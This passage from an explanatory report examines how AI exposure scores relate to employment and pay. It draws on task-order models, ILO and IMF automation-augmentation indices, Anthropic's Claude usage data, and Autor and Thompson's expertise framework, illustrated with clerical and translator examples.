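Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their conclusion is more convincing for a worker's value to the firm than for the number of workers. Suppose customers treat better output as more output, and the price falls in line with cost. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, a rise in output per worker to 2.4 then cuts employment by 35%, compared with 13% if the tasks were separate. The focus mechanism increases the fall in employment when demand is inelastic and the rise when it is elastic.

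Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful suggestion in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans answers that lawyers in this position might spend their time on strategy and win more clients, or might have less work, so that firms need fewer of them. If the last 10% takes as long per case as it did before, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, and the profession stays the same size only if clients bring ten times as many. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment would fall by 68%, assuming that labour is the only cost and firms pass all the savings on to clients.

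### How close a job is to its last task

The newsletter aleximas argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs made up of few tasks. Suppose that automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that is the only task left, but it has to keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person. On this argument, long-haul lorry drivers are in more danger than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. Driving is most of a lorry driver's job, while a consultant's day mixes analysis, client meetings and slides.

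The argument is a good reason not to take a low score as a sign of safety, but it is harder to apply. O*NET's task lists can't be used to count the tasks in a job, because the length of a list depends partly on how finely someone chose to divide the work.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Peter McCrory, the head of economics, as saying that in July 2026 no O*NET occupation had all of its tasks handled by Claude. Workers can still lose their jobs when some of their tasks need a person. If ten clerks each have one such task left, their firm can give all ten tasks to two people. Gans stresses that employers redraw jobs after automation, which a model with fixed job boundaries does not account for. The remaining tasks still provide work, but perhaps for fewer people and under a different job title.

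### The same average, spread differently

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on employment data in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They expected demand for an occupation to fall as the average exposure of its tasks rose, but to fall less, or even rise, if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. For example, a basic customer service chatbot affects most of a representative's tasks, while software that files expense reports removes one task and leaves the employee more time for the others.

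Suppose two jobs each have ten equally important tasks and an average exposure of 0.3. AI can do three of the first job's tasks completely and none of the others, while in the second job it can do 30% of every task. Hampole and colleagues measure how concentrated exposure is by its variance across tasks (the average squared distance from the mean), which is 0.21 for the first job and 0 for the second. A published occupation score is an average, so it would be the same for both jobs.

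The researchers searched CVs for employees who built AI applications at their firms, used a language model to extract the purpose of those applications, and compared the purposes with O*NET task descriptions. This gave them an exposure measure for each occupation at each firm between 2010 and 2023. Unlike most exposure scores, it covers AI that firms had adopted.

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in how easily firms could hire AI specialists. If a bank has always recruited from a university that starts to produce many AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for the bank to adopt, for reasons that have little to do with how many analysts it needs.

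An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure (a typical difference between jobs) lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. The two measures tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.67. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both would see its share fall by roughly 7%, about half the drop that its average exposure alone implies.

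Growth at firms that adopted AI offset much of the remaining decline in employment. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, high-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. But these high-paid occupations were more common at firms that adopted AI, and those firms grew faster. When Hampole and colleagues included that growth, they found that the high-paid occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Food preparation and serving occupations had hardly any exposure, but they lost employment share because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years.

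This is the best evidence that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently, but it has two serious limits. The method compares jobs with one another, so it would miss a fall in employment that affected all of them equally. The data also largely predate chatbots. Much of the AI that firms built in the 2010s had a narrow purpose, such as detecting fraud, whereas a language model can help with many parts of an office job at once. That would raise average exposure without concentrating it in a few tasks, so the offset might be weaker.

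Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) mention telephone operators as a historical extreme. Automatic switching took over the operators' work so completely that they had little other work to shift to, and demand for operators fell sharply.

### The order of the work

Even the spread of exposure across tasks doesn't capture the order of those tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps in which a person has to check what AI produces. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result. A data scientist might let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then check only the report instead of all three results. But if AI makes an error at any step, it has to try the whole series again.

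Their example has four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Call the units minutes.

| | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-easy step | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| AI-hard step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |

The person repeats the check until AI succeeds, so handing AI a single easy step takes 6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 8.6 minutes on average, more than the 8 minutes it takes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both before anyone checks. That takes 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 12.2 minutes on average, instead of 16 minutes by hand, and cuts the total to about 24. Both orders would have the same exposure score.

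AI may also be given a step that a person does better if the step sits between two that AI handles well, because bringing in a person would break the chain. In another of the paper's examples, the lowest-cost arrangement gives AI a step at which it succeeds only 30% of the time, and the total cost falls from 35.4 to 15.6. A worker can therefore stop doing a task that raters marked as unexposed, along with the tasks next to it.

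Progress in AI therefore affects workplaces in jumps. A better model changes little until it makes a chain of AI-run steps reliable enough to be worth using, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once. A few years of small effects on an occupation are weak evidence that the effects will stay small over the next few.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The steps that AI carried out came in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. These are correlations, and they concern whether AI or a person does a step, not how many people have jobs. O*NET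 doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to order each occupation's tasks. They got similar results from business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

An analyst would need values for most of the quantities in these models to turn a score into a jobs forecast, but few of those values are available for real occupations.

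| Quantity | What is available |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up | Ratings for nearly all US occupations, which vary with the rater |
| Hours that each task takes | Claude's estimates, in Anthropic's measure |
| Labour's share of cost | Official accounts for whole industries, not for one occupation's services |
| Demand elasticity and pass-through to prices | Assumed in the calculations above |
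| How far the quality of one task affects the others | Assumed in the O-ring model |
| Concentration of exposure | Estimated by Hampole and colleagues from CVs and text similarity, up to 2023 |
| Order of tasks | Written down for some business processes, generated by a language model for occupations |
| New tasks | Inferred afterwards, from labour's share of income |

Gans asks for records of how workers divide their time before and after their employer adopts AI, and for measures of how well they do the tasks that remain. For each occupation, he would also ask how elastic demand is and what expertise the remaining work requires, which affects pay as well as employment.

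Without such data, one can easily find a plausible story to fit any forecast. Customers don't call a helpline more often because the company answers more cheaply, so demand for customer service looks inelastic, and a chatbot can do much of the job. Many small businesses might want a better website if the price fell, so demand for web developers looks elastic. Both accounts match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. But a company could also use cheaper support to offer help around the clock in ten languages, with people taking the difficult calls, and a small business could build its website with AI instead of hiring a developer.

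## How do researchers tell automation from augmentation?

A chatbot's effect on helpline staff depends partly on whether it answers customers alone or drafts replies for a representative to send. Most exposure scores count both uses the same way. To separate automation from augmentation, researchers have looked at how evenly exposure spreads across a job's tasks, the job's setting, how people use AI, and what workers want from it. These methods can classify the same job differently, as they do with translation.

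### The spread of task scores

In 2023, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an index based on task scores. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025), the journal version, describes the method. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rate, from 0 to 1, how far GPT technology could automate each of 3,123 tasks from the international classification of occupations, which has 436 detailed categories. They then calculated the mean of each occupation's task scores and their standard deviation (SD), which is larger when the scores differ more.

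A job has "automation potential" if nearly all its scores are high. It has "augmentation potential" if the mean is low but some scores are high, because AI could then take over a few tasks and leave the rest to a person. The exact rules are:

automation potential: mean > 0.6 and mean − SD > 0.5

augmentation potential: mean < 0.4 and mean + SD > 0.5

Here is how they apply to four invented jobs with four tasks each.

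| Task scores | Mean | SD | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Automation potential |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Neither |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.31 | Augmentation potential |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Not affected |

The job with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 falls between the two classes because its mean is too high for augmentation and too low for automation. Yet it looks like a clear case of augmentation, since AI could do half of its tasks and hardly touch the others. Gmyrek and colleagues call such occupations "the big unknown". These occupations employed 16.2% of the world's workers, about 553 million people. The augmentation class held at most 13.5% of workers in any income group of countries, and the automation class ranged from 0.4% in low-income countries to 5.5% in high-income ones. The conclusion that generative AI will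 mainly augment work therefore leaves out a group larger than either class.

The ILO researchers asked GPT-4 only whether AI could automate a task, not whether it would help someone do it. They inferred augmentation from the mix of scores across an occupation's tasks. For primary school teachers, GPT-4 gave preparing lesson plans 0.60 and keeping discipline 0.15, so a teacher might plan faster and have more time for the children. The study by Hampole and colleagues gives this inference some support, since it found that occupations kept more of their employment when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. But the ILO index gives every task equal weight, so a job classed as augmentation could lose most of its work if its one highly exposed task fills most of the week.

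The ILO revised the index in a working paper also titled *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,640 employed people in Poland to rate tasks from their own broad occupational groups. Experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings, and an AI model used the results to score the remaining tasks. Workers know their jobs, but the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) warns that they often misjudge what a technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity.

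The revised index sorts exposed occupations into four levels of rising exposure, which the ILO calls gradients, still based on the mean and spread of task scores. The online platform eTrade for all describes the top level, Gradient 4, as jobs with high scores and little variation between tasks, which makes it the closest successor to the old automation class. Gradient 4 covers 4.7% of women's employment worldwide and 2.4% of men's, compared with 3.7% and 1.4% for the automation class. The raters and class boundaries also changed, so the increase does not measure AI's progress.

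The older vocabulary is also still in use. Another ILO working paper, *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), concludes that developing economies are less exposed to automation than advanced economies but have similar potential for augmentation.

### The setting of the job

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, International Monetary Fund economists Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) ask whether society would let AI do a job unsupervised. They think a classification based only on task scores is too narrow. They start from the abilities-based exposure score of Felten, Raj and Seamans and reduce it for occupations with high "complementarity", where AI is more likely to support workers than replace them.

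The complementarity index draws on two parts of O*NET. One is work context, the physical and social conditions of a job, such as how serious a mistake would be. People are less likely to leave AI in sole charge when mistakes are serious, as in flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease. The other is the "job zone", which reflects how much education and training an occupation requires. Pizzinelli and colleagues reason that longer training may make it easier to add AI use to a worker's other skills.

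IMF slides give judges as an example of an occupation that is highly exposed to AI but protected by its setting. If GPT-4 gave uniformly high scores to all of a judge's tasks, the ILO's 2023 rule would put judges in the automation class. The IMF adjustment would still lower their exposure score, because it treats this protection as independent of what AI can do.

The economists acknowledge that they chose the work contexts using their own judgement. They tested other versions of the adjustment and show how the results change when complementarity gets more or less weight. According to slides from the IMF (2024), no single component drives the differences between occupations, though skills clearly matter for managers, professionals and technicians. These checks show how sensitive the index is to its components, but showing that the components are the right ones would take records of where AI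 has replaced people and where it has helped them.

Pizzinelli and colleagues applied the index to workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Clerical jobs had the highest exposure after the adjustment, so the IMF and the ILO agree on clerical work. Highly exposed jobs with low complementarity were spread evenly across the earnings distribution, while those with high complementarity were mostly well paid. The second pattern is partly a result of how the index is constructed, because long training raises an occupation's complementarity score and well-paid professionals usually have long training.

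Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) used the same index in *Gen-AI*, a broader IMF study of AI and work. According to the IMF's slides, about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in high-exposure occupations. Those figures include workers in shielded occupations, such as judges, so they don't measure how many jobs are at risk of replacement.

The protection that high complementarity gives workers may also weaken. Pizzinelli and colleagues expect that AI may take over tasks even in jobs with heavy responsibility as it becomes more accurate and people trust it more. They add that workers who can't use AI well could lose out in a high-complementarity occupation even while demand for that occupation rises.

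### How people use AI

Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude, rather than jobs, into five patterns and counts two of them as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user sends short corrections, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user learns something, works through a task with Claude, or gets comments on their own work.

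The balance between automation and augmentation in Claude's chat product moved back and forth during 2025. The August totals in this table are calculated from the changes Anthropic reports.

| Conversations in chat | Augmented | Automated | Directive (included in automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

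Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with its AI in the autumn. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because the automated share was higher in November than in January.

Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's January 2026 report describes this use as mostly automated. In *The Geography of AI*, a blog post about the company's September 2025 report, Chiang puts the automated share at 77% for business API customers and 50% for consumers. The difference isn't surprising, since people seldom discuss the results with Claude when a program sends it a thousand invoices. Office and administrative tasks made up 13% of API traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points from August.

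Automation and augmentation can be hard to tell apart. A request to "make it more casual" counts as automation, while revising a text with Claude over several turns counts as augmentation, and a classifier has to separate the two. The classification also affects exposure scores, because Anthropic's observed exposure measure gives augmented use half the weight of automated use.

How people use AI also depends on who they are. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, the automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after adjusting for occupation. Because people in the same job can use AI differently, a job can't simply be classified as "automated" or "augmented".

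How much people delegate also depends on the product. Anthropic rates how many decisions users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, an agent tool that can work through a long programming task by itself, score 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, a related product. About two thirds of the gap comes from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remains when both groups use Sonnet.

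Autonomy and automation are different, though. Anthropic gives translating a document as an example of a directive request, yet translations are among the outputs that leave Claude the fewest decisions, because the original text largely determines the answer. Building a website leaves Claude far more decisions. A measure of whether a person stays involved can therefore rank these two tasks in the opposite order from a measure of how much judgement the person gives up.

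### What workers want

None of these methods measures whether workers want AI to take over a task. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and used a scale to record how much human involvement each task should keep. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, describes the study as comparing what workers want to delegate with what AI agents can do and with how much human agency workers want to keep. Workers could therefore want to do a task themselves even if it is easy to automate.

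Yu tested whether AI exposure is higher in jobs with unpleasant working conditions, using O*NET ratings of 21 conditions, such as hazards, outdoor work and repetition, across 754 US occupations. Occupations with higher AI exposure had fewer of these conditions. Much of this is the difference between office work and physical work. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the link with language-model exposure was no longer clearly different from zero. Neither result suggests that a high score means AI will relieve people of drudgery.

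Working conditions are also a poor guide to preferences. Yu cites research in which assembly workers valued parts of their physical and social work but wanted relief from rushing and safety problems. In Anthropic's survey, more than half of respondents hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI or for new kinds of jobs, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Since each group was a majority, some respondents must have wanted both, which makes sense if people judge AI task by task.

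In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the example of Hollywood screenwriters. Writers welcomed word processors, which saved them effort, but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the storytelling they are paid for. Such preferences are useful evidence about which tools workers will resist, but weaker evidence about what will happen, because employers usually decide which tools to buy and how many people to keep.

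### One translator, several classes

Suppose a company employs people to translate medicine leaflets. GPT-4 scored translation at 0.80 in the ILO's 2023 index. The other entries below are assumptions.

| Method | What the researcher would see | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of task scores | Translating, checking terms and laying out text all score 0.7 or more | Automation |
| Setting of the job | A wrong dose could kill a patient, and the work requires long training | Leans towards augmentation |
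| Pattern of use | Some translators hand over whole leaflets, others revise line by line with AI | Automation for some, augmentation for others |
| Workers' wishes | Translators would give up layout but keep the choice of words | Different for each task |

Each classification is defensible because each measures something different. A manager who wants to know which tasks the software can do needs the task scores, while one who worries about liability needs information about the setting. But even if all four classifications were augmentation, the company might still employ fewer translators next year. Acemoglu and colleagues report that employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as AI translation has improved, and that it is forecast to fall further.

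### When help for one worker costs another a job

The main objection to the distinction is that a tool that helps every worker can still reduce the number of workers an employer needs. Augmenting a task can therefore displace people from the occupation.

Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment and services supplier, has a tool that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports. Engineers check and correct what it produces, so this is augmentation by any ordinary definition. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a report that the tool has halved the average time engineers take to complete a maintenance report. If these reports took up 40% of an engineer's week, the tool would save 20% of the week, and 80 engineers could do the work of 100. To keep all 100 busy, the firm would have to find 25% more work. Whether it could would depend on demand and on what else the engineers can do.

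Acemoglu and colleagues expect this tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians because it lets these workers take on harder jobs. That may well be right, but the researchers have no wage data to test it, and the halved reporting time fits either outcome.

Anthropic found that in work conversations matching the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produces 1.34 times as much per turn as in those matching the tasks of the lowest-paid third, and users take 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concludes that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But the data cover only what happens inside conversations. If a lawyer has a long exchange with Claude and finishes a colleague's cases as well, the data won't show whether the colleague lost their job.

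"Automation" and "augmentation" are still useful words for describing how people and AI share a task. Economists studying payroll records have also sorted occupations this way to test whether employment differs between the two groups, which is better than assuming an answer.

### Five kinds of technical change

Acemoglu and colleagues replace the two categories of automation and augmentation with five. They ask whether a technology makes human expertise, meaning the know-how a task requires, more valuable. Expertise has much value in the labour market only if it is scarce. They also consider labour's share of income. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

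| Kind of change | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | May rise or fall | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls | No |
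| New task-creating | Buildings start to need fibre-optic cabling | Rises | Rises | Unambiguously |
| Expertise-levelling | A device lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |

Under this scheme, a tool that helps workers do their jobs can still lower their pay. An electrician with an electric wire stripper finishes sooner, but if the price of cable installation falls faster than the amount of work grows, installers earn less. Most of what people call augmentation would fall into one of the categories whose effect on workers is ambiguous. The economists describe only technologies that create new tasks as "unambiguously pro-worker".

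Their main illustration is three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who need training and federal certification in the United States. The first, the Automator, uses cameras and sensors to guide people without certification through a repair. The second, the Assistant, helps qualified mechanics with difficult diagnoses and paperwork. The third, Liftoff, trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few established technicians.

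The three cases affect workers differently, but a person works alongside AI in each, so a researcher who checked only for human involvement could label them all augmentation. The Automator would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because almost anyone could do the job. The Assistant makes mechanics more capable but also lets novices compete with experienced colleagues, which puts it partly in the expertise-levelling category. Liftoff creates new work without taking any from existing technicians, though the economists admit such cases may be rare.

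One sign that new tasks matter is an estimate, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But "good for workers" here means good for workers as a group. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often required more formal education. Most workers without a degree who lost their old tasks did not get the new ones. New jobs can also pay badly if many people can do them, as with most of the more than 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024.

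This is a better way of thinking than the two-way split, but it is harder to use for measurement. Real technologies usually combine several of the categories, and exposure scores leave out new tasks, the one kind of change the economists consider clearly good.

Acemoglu and colleagues are also hopeful that AI that assists workers will prevail over AI that replaces them. They argue that a tool that replaces people has to be almost flawless, while one that advises an expert can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Like the IMF's shield, this argument weakens as AI improves. The Claude Code sessions in which people hand over a whole piece of writing with one prompt suggest that users already find AI reliable enough for some work.

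### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

In Anthropic's survey, users with a larger share of automated sessions were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people over the next year. The link was strongest for pay and finding a job. These users were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, which 57% of all respondents believed. If automated use threatened the person doing the automating, the people who delegate most should have been the most worried.

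People who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more to it and expect better things from it, so delegating may not cause their optimism. Anthropic adjusted for how long respondents had used Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm, and the results hardly changed. The company says it still can't rule out this selection effect. The answers are also expectations, not records of anyone's pay or employment.

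The survey is also limited because it asks only people who choose to give work to Claude. A programmer who finishes twice as much this way has good reason to feel optimistic, but the survey may miss a claims clerk whose employer sends claims straight to an AI model, because the clerk may never have opened Claude. Respondents seemed to recognize that their own prospects differed from other people's. Only 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs.

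## How do skill and expertise change what a score means?

People in exposed occupations tend to be well paid and well educated. Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to workers whose occupations scored zero, using US survey data from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The most exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the zero-exposure group. The share of women was also 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed group.

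Earlier automation affected different people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes how, in the late 20th century, computers took over middle-income factory work and routine clerical jobs while making programmers, designers and analysts more productive. Older exposure scores still reflected that history. In its comparison, one score from 2017 and another from 2018 either fall as pay rises or show no link to it, while scores published since 2020 rise with pay. But in an average of five scores, exposure peaks in occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree, and the best-paid jobs, mostly doctors and chief executives, score near the middle.

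The same paper ranked occupations by how often people used Claude as a helper, and separately by how often they handed it whole tasks. Occupations near the top of the helper ranking paid up to $7,000 a year more on average than those near the top of the whole-task ranking. That may mean well-paid work is harder to hand over. But the pay data are from 2022, and the usage records don't separate work from personal use.

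High pay often reflects knowledge that few people have. If AI supplies that knowledge, pay may fall even while many people still do the job. But the knowledge may become more valuable if AI takes over only the routine work around it. Both cases count as exposure in task ratings. Models of demand aren't enough to predict the effect on pay either, because they cover how many workers employers want but not how expertise limits the number of people who can do the job.

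### Simple tasks and expert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) build a model around that limit. They assume that a worker who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the reverse. They also assume that tasks come in bundles, so each worker has to do every task in the job that machines don't. For example, professionals keep their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

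When automation removes an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people can do it, and those people earn more. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, and their entry into the occupation holds pay down. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) illustrate both cases with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

| | Machines take expert tasks | Machines take simple tasks |
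|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Wages | Stay the same or fall | Rise |

The prediction that AI widens entry to a job follows more directly than the prediction that it narrows entry. Suppose a job has three equally long tasks, with difficulty levels of 2, 5 and 8, and ten possible applicants, one at each skill level from 1 to 10. If AI takes over one task, a third of the job is exposed whichever task it is, but the number of people who qualify depends on the task and on how employers judge applicants.

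| | Applicants who can do the hardest remaining task | Applicants at or above the average difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 6 |
| AI takes the level-2 task | 3 | 4 |
| AI takes the level-8 task | 6 | 7 |

In Autor and Thompson's formal model, workers must be able to do a job's hardest task. Automating the expert task therefore doubles the number of qualified applicants, but automating the simple task disqualifies nobody, since anyone who could do the whole job can still do the rest of it. The pool shrinks only if employers judge applicants on something closer to their average ability across tasks. That is plausible, because being mediocre at the hard task matters more when it takes up the whole day.

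In the model, employment growth can also be a bad sign for workers. Once machines can do all of an occupation's expert tasks, anyone can enter, so employment jumps and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. As automation advances further, employment slowly shrinks again. Automation in the model always raises output but never makes everybody better off.

Autor and Thompson (2026) use the same reasoning in *Beyond Job Displacement* to explain how one technology can both raise the barriers to elite occupations and open expert work to more people.

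### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical occupations. Both involved a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so they would have had similar scores on a simple measure of exposure.

Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping and left the clerks with problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks also lost routine tasks, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, but these were the more expert part of their job. They were left largely with counting, stocking and weighing.

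| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 31% while their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13%. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

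Two occupations can't prove the theory. The growth of large shops and warehouses might have created stockroom jobs regardless of changes to the paperwork. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined because firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above 1 for what each occupation produces, which is a strong assumption for work such as bookkeeping.

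### A test on 303 occupations

For the wider test, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in task descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on someone's opinion of each job. They count a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and its appearance makes the subject easy to guess. "Catheter" would presumably score high, since it seldom appears outside medicine, while "carry" would score low. Occupations whose descriptions contain more expert words pay more, which gives the measure some support.

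They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. The two databases describe similar work in different words, so software measured how close each pair of descriptions was in meaning and sorted tasks into those that occupations had lost, kept or gained. Errors seem likely, because a change in writing style could look like a change in the work.

The results across 303 US occupations match the predictions. Between 1980 and 2018, relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones, and rose in those that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. Employment fell where the required expertise increased and grew where it decreased.

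The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them. When AI takes over an occupation's expert tasks, the two effects on employment oppose each other, because there is less for people to do but more people can do the work that remains. When AI takes over the simple tasks, both effects reduce employment.

The distinction also helps explain why pay did not consistently fall in routine occupations, even though computers reduced employment in them. Autor and Thompson calculated how much expertise each occupation would have required if all its routine tasks from 1977 had vanished. Pay later fell where that calculation implied a loss of expertise and rose where it implied a gain. Something similar may happen with AI, but different expert tasks are at risk because language models can do tasks that computers in the 1980s could not.

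### Which tasks AI would remove

Anthropic did a similar calculation using records of Claude use from November 2025. In its January 2026 report, it found that the tasks people bring to Claude require more education than tasks in the economy as a whole. Anthropic estimates that if those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would be less skilled on average.

The effect depends on which tasks an occupation loses. On Autor and Thompson's theory, pay should come under pressure for travel agents, who would lose the complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets and collecting payments. It should hold up better for property managers, who would lose the bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts and deal with people.

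The calculation assumes that a task leaves the job once people use Claude for it. But about half of that month's chat conversations counted as augmentation, where the person still works on the task, as a travel agent does when planning a trip with Claude. The estimate is best read as a guide to which skills would lose their value if people handed over these tasks entirely.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) accounts for tasks that people still do but that AI makes easier. Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, and then to rate it again assuming the worker had a capable AI assistant. They combined these ratings with an estimate of which tasks AI could fully automate to calculate how many more people would qualify for each occupation.

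Occupations with nearly identical exposure scores differed widely in the number of newly qualified people. That number generally rose with an occupation's expertise, then dropped sharply for the most expert occupations. Few workers are close to qualifying for these occupations, so even a large reduction in what the jobs require lets in few newcomers. An AI system might help nurse practitioners do parts of a diagnosis that used to need a physician, but the most specialised roles have no comparably large group of workers who are nearly qualified.

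Hosseini and Lichtinger simulated how both forces would affect US wages. Easier entry on its own narrowed the pay gaps between occupations, because people moved into better-paid work. Time savings widened the gaps, because they were largest in expert occupations. With both forces combined, pay inequality rose. In a separate simulation in which AI only made retraining easier, the number of people in legal occupations, including lawyers and judges, eventually more than doubled and their pay fell by about a sixth. That simulation assumes no change in demand or productivity, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast.

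The basic expertise ratings were stable across language models and agreed well with education and pay. The ratings of what AI would change are less certain, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say they are hard to validate. These ratings also leave out new tasks, which could make an occupation harder again.

### Job postings after ChatGPT

According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks.

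Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job. A human resources specialist, for instance, might have less paperwork and spend more time on difficult disputes between staff. Pay fell where AI could do the specialised parts. The university says this can apply to junior software engineers.

Other accounts of the wage result are more cautious. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise required and did not rise where automation lowered it. Klein Teeselink, interviewed by Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, called the evidence early and described a relative gap between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. The safest conclusion is that, among equally exposed jobs, pay has done better where AI can do the simple tasks than where it can do the expert ones. This conclusion agrees with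 Autor and Thompson.

The fall in postings is harder to reconcile with their prediction that employment grows when a job becomes easier. The 6.1% fall is an average across exposed occupations of both kinds, so it can't show whether the jobs that became easier grew or shrank. Postings also don't measure employment directly. If more people can do the work, an employer may need fewer advertisements to fill each vacancy, so postings could fall while employment rises.

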